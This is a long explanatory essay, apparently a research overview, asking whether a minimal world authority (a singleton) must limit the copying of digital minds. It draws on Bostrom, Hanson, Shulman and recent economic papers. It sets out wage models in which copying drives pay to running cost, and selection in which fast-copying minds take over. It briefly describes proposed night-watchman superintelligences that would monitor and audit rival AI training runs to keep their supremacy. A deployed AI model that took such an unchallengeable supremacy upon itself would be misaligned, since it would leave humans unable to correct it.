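# Must a Minimal Singleton Regulate the Copying of Digital Minds?

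## The question and the ideas it rests on

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. In a minimal singleton, that agency does only a few jobs and leaves everything else to others. The question is whether such an agency would have to control the copying of digital minds, which are minds that run as software. It grew out of work by the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the 1990s and 2000s, and the answer depends on economics and evolution about as much as on political philosophy.

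Suppose the world has one global law, which forbids war, and one authority strong enough to enforce it. States, cities and private contracts settle everything else. One inhabitant is a digital mind who works as a contract lawyer. One night somebody starts a copy of her on spare hardware, and the next day both go to work. If the number doubled every night and there were enough hardware, there would be a billion of her within a month. This wouldn't break the law, because nobody has attacked anybody. But all these lawyers would need work, and they might want votes and a share of their state's payments to the poor. Does the authority have to step in? On what grounds could it, when its only job is to keep the peace?

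### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton by two powers that the agency at the top must have. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Two singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

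The definition leaves the form of the agency open. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all count. An earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), also includes a stable alliance of leading powers. The strangest candidate is a moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow it and can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone is under it. Even without a capital city or officials, such a code is a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide.

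A singleton also doesn't have to be conspicuous. It may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom suggested that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each party gains by not holding back. His examples are arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolutionary paths that lead to dreadful outcomes. The copying question comes from the last example, since a population of copyable minds can evolve very quickly.

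### What makes one minimal

If a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation goes wrong with it. A badly run state today loses ground to its neighbours, or its people leave, or they see how other countries are run and want the same. A singleton has no neighbours, so it faces none of these pressures. This is the obvious reason for wanting it to have few duties.

A minimal singleton keeps the two powers Bostrom describes, including the ability to tax and to redraw territory, but its mandate allows it to use them only for a few purposes. The model is the night-watchman state that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous, a government whose only functions are to protect people from violence and theft and to guard its own monopoly on force.

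Two recent proposals apply the idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a system whose purview is "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace". It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism and leave ordinary murders to national police. It would also block or audit any training run that might produce a rival ASI, because a rival could stop it from doing the rest. Its duties are broader than "world peace" suggests, since it would also prevent premature claims to outer space, AI-enforced authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations between countries.

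Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the nightwatchman idea to other star systems. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a watchman, which would enforce a universal code in the new colony: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. Within those limits, the colonists would govern themselves however they liked. Both watchmen would monitor new ASIs, and the one on the probe would probably need to audit how the colony uses its computers. Neither proposal contains a limit on how many digital minds may exist.

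Bostrom also used the word "minimalist" for a singleton that could run without much disruption to its inhabitants' lives. But its mandate would be broad. It would steer the evolution of everything living under it, perhaps with separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. The copying question is about a singleton whose mandate is minimal, not one that people barely notice. If "minimal" only meant "unobtrusive", the question would be trivial, because a singleton could regulate every copy ever made and still qualify.

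### What copying is, and who does it

Some digital minds would be emulations (called uploads in older texts), which are models of a particular human brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how to make one. Researchers would first learn how small brain units, such as single cells or synapses, change state in response to their inputs. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit with its internal state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. Nobody has done it with a human brain. Copying an emulation would mean reading out its state and writing it into a second piece of hardware while the original kept running. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. A copy of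 the contract lawyer could start work at once, without going through childhood or law school.

Other digital minds would be AI systems with no human original. The copied part of a system built on a neural network is its weights, a file of numbers adjusted through long and expensive training. To run the system, an operator loads the weights onto processors. Each running copy of a digital mind is an instance, and copying means starting another one, which requires loading the weights again but not repeating the training. Instances are a little harder to count than with emulations, since one loaded set of weights can handle many separate conversations at once, and it isn't obvious whether that is one instance or many.

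Hardware and energy account for nearly all the cost of an extra instance. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) noted that exact reproduction is quick and easy "provided computer hardware is available", and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as what it produces covers the cost of making it. In a footnote, they also asked whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Instances can be counted without answering that question, but lawmakers who give each person one vote or one payment would soon have to answer it.

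Reproduction is the broader term and covers any creation of new digital minds, including exact copies, altered copies and newly trained systems. Training a new mind costs far more than copying an old one, and the result is less predictable. A trainer doesn't know exactly what the new mind will be like, whereas an employer who has worked with one digital contract lawyer knows what a copy will be like. But there is no sharp line between copying and training, because someone can copy a mind and then train the copy a little further. A rule that covered only exact copies would therefore leave most kinds of reproduction unregulated.

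Whoever holds power over a digital mind decides whether it is copied. Hanson imagined the emulated lawyer deciding for herself. She has to imagine being the copy and ask whether she would find life worth living on the wages she could earn, perhaps after paying back a loan for her own hardware. A large family of copies might centralise the decision to keep its members from underbidding one another. A company that owns an AI system can start or stop instances as demand changes, and a state could do the same with soldiers or officials. A thief could also do this with a stolen copy, and Hanson worried about pirates who run millions of illicit copies as slaves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accordingly assign the duty to consider an AI's welfare both to its original developer and to whoever causes a particular instance to exist. They point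 out that profit-seeking firms and states may lack the sympathies that usually restrain human parents.

### Malthus, and why he has been wrong so far

The worry about copying is a new version of an argument made by Thomas Robert Malthus, the English political economist who published his essay on population in 1798. He held that higher wages could not last without some check on births. When workers earn more, more of their children survive, and those children grow up to compete for work, which drives wages back down. Population grows until the typical income only just covers subsistence, a state now called the Malthusian condition. Bostrom pointed out that Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation, since in the second edition he called the prospects for easing the problem "far from being entirely disheartening".

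Average income has risen over the two centuries since, which is possible only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom credits two limits on population growth. The first is motivation. People want sex, company and children in moderate quantities, and very few want as many descendants as possible. If many did, far more men would try to donate to sperm banks. The second is biology. A couple can have only about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature.

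Some groups come closer to the limit. The Hutterites, a religious community, have averaged around nine children per woman, and the Amish have long doubled their numbers about every twenty years. But doubling in twenty years is only about 3.5 per cent growth a year, which a fast-growing economy can exceed. Hanson expected economic growth to overtake the fastest rate at which humans can have babies. He also cautioned against concluding too much from the record, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, and a minority that values very large families might still eventually dominate.

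Digital minds would completely remove the biological limit on population growth. Bostrom estimated that a population of emulations could double in days or less. If it doubled every week, it would multiply by about four and a half quadrillion in a year, so it would run out of hardware long before the year was over. Most minds might still not want to copy themselves freely, but the few that did could supply the growth on their own. The historical record is the best evidence against Malthus, but it comes from a population protected by both biology and motivation, and copying removes the first protection and weakens the second.

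### The argument in four steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument for regulation:

1. Copying digital minds is cheap.
2. Unrestricted cheap copying produces a competition that destroys much of what people value.
3. Only a global authority can stop that competition.
4. Therefore even a minimal singleton must limit copying.

A reader can reject any one step of the argument and still accept the others. For example, a reader might doubt that copies are cheap. Making a copy may cost almost nothing while the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to run it stay expensive. The number of minds would then grow only as fast as someone could build and power the machines, and producing the billion lawyers would take much longer than a month. This would delay the outcome the argument predicts, but the argument would fail only if machines stayed so scarce that population never caught up with the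 economy.

The claim about destruction, which includes falling wages and the spread of whichever minds copy most, is more contested. Hanson accepted that both would probably happen but denied that the result would be bad. He argued that total wealth should rise, and that those who copied themselves would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. In a later blog post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he welcomed Malthusian competition among digital minds as a cure for a culture that he thinks is drifting into dysfunction. Even Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against treating the bad outcome as the default, and argued about what would follow if it were.

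Bostrom and Hanson have fairly similar views on the need for a global authority. Bostrom held that only a singleton could control evolution, because a local power that tried would lose out to rivals that did not. Hanson did not want a ban on emulations, but he thought that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, a ban would only delay them until some country developed them. Someone can therefore accept that local limits would fail and still see no need for limits. It is equally coherent to think that unrestricted copying would be a disaster and that states or associations could prevent it among themselves.

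The step to the conclusion has a gap. Even if copying would ruin much of what people value, and only the singleton could prevent this, a singleton whose one job is to prevent war would not have failed at that job if a billion lawyers ended up poor. To show that the singleton must regulate copying, the argument needs one of two further premises. The first is that copying would undermine the few things the singleton exists to do, so it has to limit copying to keep the peace or any other promise in its mandate. The second is that the singleton ought to protect what people value in general. In that case, its mandate was too narrow to begin with, and the argument is really one against having a singleton that minimal.

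## How cheap copying lowers incomes

The case for regulating copies starts with wages. A state can absorb a few thousand extra contract lawyers, but it has a problem if no lawyer can earn more than the price of her own hardware and electricity. Hanson explained in 1994 how that could happen even if nobody is greedy or foolish.

### The contract lawyer's offer

The lawyer in Hanson's example doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and any painting she owns, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thought the lawyer might plausibly agree if the copy's wages, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

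Now suppose nobody offers a gift. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from her wages and still have enough left to be glad she exists. The lawyer's own feelings shift the required income a little, since she may like the company and dislike the competition for clients. Together, these factors determine the lowest expected income at which she will agree to another copy.

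Suppose lawyers earn 200,000 a year and one lawyer would work for as little as 40,000. She agrees to be copied. Her copy has the same mind and gets the same offer, so it agrees too, and this continues until there are so many lawyers that the wage has dropped to 40,000. Other lawyers may find copying repugnant, but their refusal doesn't keep the wage up, because the willing ones can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing copiers, enough that they couldn't successfully conspire to keep wages high. Many of the original lawyers would lose their work even though there were more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one woman.

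Wages in other trades would fall too. If plumbers earned more than the lawyer's minimum plus the cost of learning plumbing, someone would lend a copy the money to retrain. Hanson expected some friction, because jobs differ and people learn most of a job from the colleagues around them. He thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack ordinary bodies. He also thought a family of near-identical minds would do worse in trades that depend on creativity. Neither limit protects contract lawyers, and a large number of standardised lawyers might even find it easier to build a reputation.

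The wage might stop falling at the lowest income that any capable mind will accept, which could be quite comfortable, or it might fall to running cost, below which a mind can't pay for its own hardware and energy. Hanson thought that few of the people today who could become productive emulations would work for bare subsistence, so with fixed values the wage would stop at the higher level. But he didn't expect values to stay fixed, since the minds that accept the least would multiply the most.

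### The wage at which copying stops

In a footnote, Hanson mentioned a standard way of modelling production, in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and of other capital. Written out, it is Y = A·K^a·N^(1−a), where:

- Y is the total output of the economy in a year.
- N is the number of minds at work.
- K is the amount of everything else that production needs. Here it stands for things that are hard to make more of, such as land, energy and materials.
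- A is productivity, meaning how much output a given K and N yield.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on K. If K rises by 1 per cent, output rises by about a per cent.

In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, so the wage is (1−a)·A·(K/N)^a. Starting more copies raises the number of workers, N, but not the supply of land and energy, K. Each worker then has less to work with and adds less, so the wage falls. A lender profits from funding another copy as long as the wage is above c, the running cost of one instance. If the minds will accept any wage that keeps them running, copying continues until the wage equals c, at which point the number of minds is N = K·((1−a)A/c)^(1/a).

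If a is one third and the wage starts at ten times running cost, K/N has to fall to a thousandth of its initial value for the wage to fall to running cost. The population therefore grows a thousandfold, and output grows a hundredfold. Workers as a group still get two thirds of output, but they now have to spend all of it on running costs. The other third goes to the owners of land, energy and materials, whose income is a hundred times higher.

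The formula fixes the split of income between workers and owners. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) notes that economists long treated a constant labour share as an established fact, and that Cobb and Douglas, the formula's namesakes, showed how competitive markets could produce it. A digital economy may not keep labour's share constant, but the result that matters here is the more general one that adding workers when K is scarce raises output and lowers the wage.

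If factories and mines could expand everything in K as fast as the population grew, K/N would stay the same, and so would the wage. This is why Shulman and Bostrom tied the fall towards "machine subsistence levels" to natural resources becoming a limiting factor. The model also simplifies by holding c constant. A growing population would bid up the price of energy, which would raise c and stop the copying sooner, though the workers would still earn only enough to keep running.

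Whether a person gains depends on what she owns. Hanson argued that most people who never uploaded could get richer if they held a mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to copies. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," he wrote. Someone with nothing to sell but her labour would lose. She might not even survive on the new wage, since Shulman and Bostrom expect a digital mind to need much less income than a biological human for the same standard of living. They add that obsolete digital minds could be in the same position.

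Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world run by emulations ("ems"). He estimated that by the time scanners had copied 1,000 humans and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds were available, almost all wages would have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. A single brilliant lawyer could charge a premium for all her copies, but competition from a thousand rivals would remove most of it. Ems who were paid at all would earn about the same. Although each worker would be poor, Hanson expected wages to take a growing share of world income, which the formula above doesn't allow.

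Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book for Econlib and objected to its description of humans as "marginalized". He argued that if humans owned most of the em economy, they'd be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had chosen the word for people who mind no longer being at the centre of the action, even when they understand that humans could own most of the wealth for a while. Caplan also doubted that the wealth would last. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriation in each em generation would add up to about 40 per cent a year. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. So owners benefit in the model only while somebody enforces their property rights.

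### The race between copies and growth

The model compares the economy before and after copying. How long the change takes depends on how fast wealth and the number of copies grow. Suppose wealth doubles every year and pays out a steady share as income, the number of copies doubles every month, and income per head starts at 100 times running cost. After t months, income per head is 100 × 2^(t/12) ÷ 2^t times running cost. It falls to running cost after about 7.2 months, when wealth has grown by half and the number of copies has grown about 150-fold.

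This calculation treats the growth of wealth as fixed, although the copies also produce things. The production formula can account for their work. If K doubles every year and the number of copies doubles every month, with a at one third as before, the wage still falls, but only a third as fast, because each new worker adds to output. It takes about 22 months to fall by a factor of 100. A fall that large requires about three and a half million times as many minds as at the start, all with hardware to run on.

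In *Re: Uploaded memories*, an email to a discussion list, Hanson (1999) gave figures for the same race in the past. For many millennia, the economy doubled about every 900 years and incomes stayed near subsistence. Incomes have risen in the last few centuries, as the economy has doubled about every 15 years. Hanson expected the number of copies to grow faster than even an economy that doubled every year.

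The number of copies doesn't have to grow faster than the economy for ever, though. Once wages have fallen close to running cost, it only has to grow as fast as the economy to keep them there. In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles every few weeks, partly because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce anything else, and wages are still close to running cost. Whenever the wage rises above the rent of a machine, someone can make money by running another worker on another machine.

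A population of digital minds that kept doubling at a steady rate would eventually outgrow its resources, even if civilisation spread into space. Bostrom pointed out that expansion in all directions at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, that is, in proportion to a fixed power of time. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the time since departure, so it becomes eight times as large between year 100 and year 200. To keep doubling every year, a population would have to multiply by about 10^30 over the same century. It would run out of matter first, so at some stage the minds must either copy less or have less each.

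Caplan had tried another way out some years before the book, in a post for Econlib (2009). He argued that economics is about value rather than matter, and suggested that if people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, growth could continue in simulations, with everyone presiding over a private utopia. Readers replied that simulations need computers, and that a finite supply of computing forces a choice between better scenery and more minds to enjoy it. Tyler Cowen, another economist, suggested that Caplan was helping Hanson's case, since virtual people might be the easiest virtual thing to produce. I think the readers were right, at least where anyone may copy freely. Virtual goods could make life at a given income much more pleasant, but a machine that runs a utopia for one mind could run several more minds instead.

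### Machines as the limit

The 22-month calculation requires millions of times more hardware in under two years, and nobody can build that. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, citing a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. If an emulation needed no more than a brain does, all the world's computers together could run between 1,000 and 100,000 emulated people. The billion contract lawyers would need at least ten thousand times the world's capacity.

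This count excludes the AI instances running today, which are not emulations and are harder to count. But they face the same kind of limit, because each one uses chips and energy that could be used for something else.

Restrepo's figures imply that computing capacity doubled about every 2.7 years from 1980 to 2007 and about every 1.6 years from 2007 to 2023, although the two estimates cover different kinds of machine. If the number of digital minds grew at those rates while the economy kept doubling every 15 years, the hundredfold fall in income per head that took seven months in the first calculation would take between 12 and 22 years. That would give governments time to react, but it is still less than a human generation.

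Hanson expected factories to do far better. His book assumes that the economy doubles every month, based partly on 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He listed zoning, regulation, natural resources and location as bottlenecks, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just some of them.

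Caplan has the stronger case on speed. The printer estimate assumes that machines can make the other half of the parts within weeks, which is most of what is in dispute. But slow growth doesn't prevent low wages. Farmers lived near subsistence for millennia in an economy that hardly grew. If bottlenecks slowed the economy more than they slowed production of the machines that minds run on, Caplan's objection would support Hanson's forecast of low wages.

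Suppose instead that the machines stay scarce. Human lawyers then do fairly well, because their digital rivals are expensive to run. A digital lawyer can charge the same high fees, but she has to give most of the money to the owner of her machine, who could otherwise rent it to another copy of her. Scarce hardware therefore keeps wages up, but it doesn't leave digital minds much better off unless they own their machines or someone limits how many copies may compete for them.

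### Owners, customers and clans

If a firm owns the lawyer, as firms own AI systems now, her lowest acceptable income no longer limits the number of instances. The firm adds instances until one more would bring in no more than it costs to run. With many competing firms, this is the same stopping point as in the model. Ownership by firms makes the low-wage outcome more likely because it removes the more comfortable of the two levels at which the wage might have stopped.

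Owning ems as slaves might not be very profitable, however. Hanson observed that low wages would remove most of the gain, since an owner who collects a wage equal to running cost has nothing left after paying for the hardware. Caplan was more worried about how owners would treat ems. He argued that employers rarely use pain on free workers because those workers would quit, and that ems might not be able to. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and got results quickly. Hanson replied that most people in history had not been slaves, even under strong competition, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. Their disagreement is about how minds would live at a given wage, and it gives neither man a reason to expect a higher wage.

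Caplan also asked why anyone would copy normal people. He said employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, docile workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would then be wrong. Hanson quoted this answer in *My Questions For Bryan* and said he couldn't see how it affected most of those details, including fast population growth pushing wages down. Hanson is right about wages, because personality affects the model only through the lowest income a mind will accept, and docile workaholics would presumably accept less.

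Another doubt is whether anyone would want so many workers. In the 1999 exchange, the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that most of the work of colonising the solar system would be routine and need relatively few uploads. He said demand for lawyers might explode, with "even the lawyers themselves" needing one, but thought it more likely that minds would spread out into new and less competitive ways of living. Hanson took him to be predicting less demand for intelligent labour, which Hanson considered unlikely. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's posts, asked what all these ems would produce and why anyone would want as many of them as possible. Human population grows because people want sex and children, he argued, and he asked what the equivalent would be for software.

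Hanson answered the question about products by saying that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence. For ems, that would be computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. In his lawyer case, lenders fund copies because each one is profitable, whether or not they want a large population. Weak demand would make the population smaller, since the wage would fall to running cost after fewer copies, but it would not keep the wage above running cost. The wage would stay higher only as long as demand for labour grew faster than anyone could add workers.

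Large families of copies could limit their copying to keep their wages up. In *The Age of Em*, these families, which Hanson calls clans, negotiate over pay as a unit. The production formula gives an idea of how much this would help. Suppose one clan supplied all the world's labour and wanted to maximise its total profit. It would take into account that each new copy lowers the wage of every existing member, but it would still keep copying until the wage fell to 1/(1−a) times running cost. With a at one third, the wage would be only one and a half times running cost, and the population would be about 30 per cent of what open competition would produce.

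A clan that cared about its members' average income would stop copying much earlier, and so could a clan in a trade where clients had few substitutes. But either clan would have to keep rivals out. With wages that high, a lender could pay to train another mind in the trade, and would only have to train her once before copying her. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, which leaves plenty of rivals. An agreement among all of them might work. Hanson acknowledged that strong global coordination to regulate copying could keep wages up, but added that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

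Reluctance to make copies has the same weakness. Even if most minds disliked copying themselves, the wage would hold only if almost no capable mind were willing to do it at that wage.

### Recent models of AI and wages

Economists have recently begun to model something close to copying, though their models usually leave out digital minds. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that we know how to do every kind of economically valuable work with enough computing power. Computers can then do the same work as people, and a person's wage depends on how much computing her work saves. If renting the computers that could replace a lawyer costs 50,000 a year, no client will pay a human lawyer more than that. Her wage stays at that level while the economy keeps growing with the supply of computers, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

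But total human wages don't fall in his model. Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, the economy would gain by letting them move, and a competitive economy would already have made that change. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AGI. Individual workers can still lose badly, especially when an advance in software suddenly automates the last task that only they could do.

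This does not refute Hanson, because the two make different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's main model, only human skill and computing power are scarce, and computing power can grow without limit. He notes that the argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone else for them. This is the case in which K is scarce. Restrepo considers the danger limited, in part because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns to such resources, combined, would still rise. People who own some land or energy would receive part of those returns, but a contract lawyer who rents everything she uses would get only the wage.

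*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, covers only the period to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in cognitive occupations, which include law and office work, are 11.5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, while wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario, and they leave out rapid advances in robotics and the possibility that job losses reduce demand and cause further losses.

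In the model, wages outside the office rise because AI can't do that work. When AI takes over only some tasks, it acts like K in the production formula, so each remaining worker has more to work with and earns more. A copy that can do everything a worker does acts like N and drives the wage down. The past looks more like the first case. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would still raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries it covers. In the paper's model, however, more automation lowers wages beyond a certain point, and unrestricted copying of minds that can do any job would be far past that point.

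All three papers are about human workers and treat AI as equipment, with no minimum acceptable income, property or debts. Applying them to minds with interests of their own therefore requires reinterpreting them. In Restrepo's model, a digital mind that rented its computers would earn exactly what the computers cost, and everything above that would go to the computers' owners. Hanson, and Shulman and Bostrom, do write about minds that could want a better income, but none of them fitted a model to data. The evidence for very low digital wages is therefore economic reasoning, which is fairly strong where copying is free and natural resources are scarce, but much weaker on how soon either condition would hold.

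## How copying selects for some values over others

Unrestricted copying would also change who makes up the population, even where everybody is rich. Every digital lawyer in a city could earn ten times her running cost, and a few years later most of the city's residents could still be copies of the few people who liked copying themselves. If those few cared about different things from everyone else, the city's values would change even if nobody changed their mind.

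### Selection among the rich

Suppose 1 per cent of a population multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest in each round of copying. If the ordinary minds double in a round, the fast copiers grow by a factor of 2.2. If the ordinary minds only replace themselves, the fast copiers grow by a factor of 1.1. In both cases, the ratio of fast copiers to everyone else rises by a tenth per round. It starts at 1 to 99, so the two groups are equal after n rounds, where:

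1.1^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

If a round takes a week, the fast copiers make up half the population in under a year, and 99 per cent of it 48 weeks after that.

Starting from a tiny number delays this less than one might expect. A single fast copier among a billion minds would need about 217 rounds, or a little over four years. A smaller copying advantage delays it more. If the original 1 per cent multiply only 1 per cent faster than the rest, they need about 460 rounds, or nearly nine years.

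This calculation doesn't include income. Suppose the ordinary minds grow by 5 per cent a round, the fast copiers by 15.5 per cent and total wealth by 20 per cent. After 48 rounds the average mind is about 300 times richer than at the start, and half of all minds are fast copiers. Wealth can't grow like that for ever, but the population can change this much before growth stops. Conversely, if every mind copied itself at the same rate, wages could fall to running cost while the mix of values stayed the same.

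Humans also differ in how fast they multiply. Bostrom cites a twin study that found reproductive fitness about 20 per cent higher among Roman Catholic women than among women of other religions. That is twice the fast copiers' advantage, but a human generation takes around 25 years, so 48 rounds would take 1,200 years. Many children also leave their parents' religion, whereas a copy starts with exactly her original's values.

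The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, but it might shrink as fast copiers crowd into the same trades or as other minds respond by copying more. The calculation also counts minds rather than resources, and a family of a billion copies who rent everything they use may have a smaller share of resources than one old landowner. Both points matter for whether selection would decide what the future looks like.

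### Two bad futures

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom described two futures that selection among digital minds could produce, without predicting either. He was arguing against the assumption that evolution can be relied on to lead somewhere good because it has led from microbes to us. He pointed out that any species able to ask where evolution leads will have a similar history, even if life on nearly every other planet died out early.

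In one of Bostrom's futures, emulations learn to split their minds into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. A contract lawyer stops doing her own arithmetic because she can rent a better arithmetic module. Then she hires a language module to write her letters, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and manages her personal life. Modules that fit a common standard can work with more partners, so they spread. An emulation who keeps all her own faculties may enjoy using them, but she is less efficient, and over time her kind loses ground. Eventually there might be no whole minds left, and nobody conscious to benefit from a very productive economy. Bostrom did not object to machines replacing humans as such, since he thought a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

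This future depends on modules working well outside the minds they came from. Bostrom conceded that modules might have to be tailored so closely to one another that a bundle of roughly human size works best. But he saw no good reason to count on this, because human minds evolved under the constraints of human neurons. The scenario also assumes that consciousness brings no economic advantage, and nobody knows whether that is true.

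In the other future, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom imagined drab and repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Suppose two lawyers each have eleven waking hours. One works all eleven, and the other works ten and plays the piano for one. The first earns 10 per cent more, and if she spends the extra money on copies, her family may grow 10 per cent faster. The piano players would then be the slower-growing group in the 48-round calculation.

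Bostrom doubted that copies would keep playing the piano just to impress people. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a fit bird can sustain one, and much human art and humour may have started as the same kind of display. But much natural display serves to attract mates, which copies don't need. A client could also judge a lawyer's skill by paying an auditor to inspect her mind directly. And some displays have little value in themselves. Bostrom's example was the potlatch of the Kwakiutl, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

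Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that competition could help digital minds concentrate better and give them either more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Selection favours whichever motive makes them more productive, and we can't determine which one that is from economics alone. A world of minds that enjoy endless work would still lack most of the things Bostrom listed as giving life meaning, but it would be much better than a world of minds that work out of fear.

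Assadi also explains that it would be risky to wait and see, because competition may change what the people in charge want. If they later get a chance to stop competing and choose a direction, they will choose according to the values competition has given them. After 48 weeks of fast copying, half the electorate in a vote on whether to limit copying would be fast copiers.

### Losing what one has, or only a share

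Bostrom calls minds that have kept consciousness and a taste for leisure "eudaemonic". He describes two ways other minds could outcompete them. The eudaemonic minds could lose their resources and die out, as a species does when a more efficient one takes over its food supply. Or they could keep their resources, and perhaps their numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth shrinks towards zero because the other minds keep growing in number and wealth.

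Bostrom called the second outcome a disaster as well, since the growing part would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic minds could have put to better use. If the piano players own a planet and the workaholics take the rest of the galaxy, the piano players lose nothing they own, but there will be far less music than there could have been.

A shrinking share isn't always a loss, though. Bostrom says later in the paper that the aim is to maximise the total resources of eudaemonic minds, or at least to keep that total above zero. Other kinds of mind could help if they made the economy big enough. His example is a population of robots that own property but feel nothing. A group whose share falls from a half to a tenth while the economy grows a hundredfold has twenty times as much as before. So it matters whether the fast copiers add to what others have or claim resources that others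 would otherwise have claimed. An authority that protects property can prevent the eudaemonic minds from losing what they own, but it has no obvious reason to preserve their share.

### Why exact copying would not be enough

If dangerous kinds of mind cause the trouble, one might try to prevent them from arising. Part of this is easy with software, because an operator can check a copy against the original several times before running it, and error-correcting codes can make accidental changes as rare as anyone likes. Digital minds could therefore do without the copying errors that biological evolution depends on.

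But a mind can change without any copying error. According to Bostrom, minds that swap modules may end up with traits that none of them had before, a new mental ability may affect the old ones unpredictably, and people grow up, learn and pick up ideas. Preventing all of this would mean banning experiments, enhancement and social change, and Bostrom thought such a static society would be undesirable in itself.

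Exact copying also does not change which minds exist at the start. Some people alive today would surely upload themselves if they could, make many copies and give up their leisure to make more. Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Perfect copying would help them because every descendant would fully share their desire to make copies, whereas people who want large families may have children who don't.

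For these reasons Bostrom proposed bans only as a supplement, for cases where a specific danger is foreseeable and a ban takes few resources and is ethically acceptable. One example is a law against powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values. He relied mainly on changing which minds profit from multiplying, for example through taxes.

### Families that delete their members

Selection could also act on whole families of copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that it would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, usually by letting the group delete them.

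Suppose the contract lawyer does her best work at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. Her family saves her state at that moment. For each short job, they start a copy from the saved state, delete her when she finishes and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Clients never get a tired or bored lawyer, and the hardware never has to run one who is asleep. Shulman thought this could raise productivity severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the family can save a new state once she has read the files and make copies from that.

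He expected even larger gains from experiments, because the gains accumulate. A family could teach a million copies of the lawyer by different methods, keep the one who learned most and use her as the template for the next million. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make her better at her job. The family has to delete the failures each time to free hardware for the next round.

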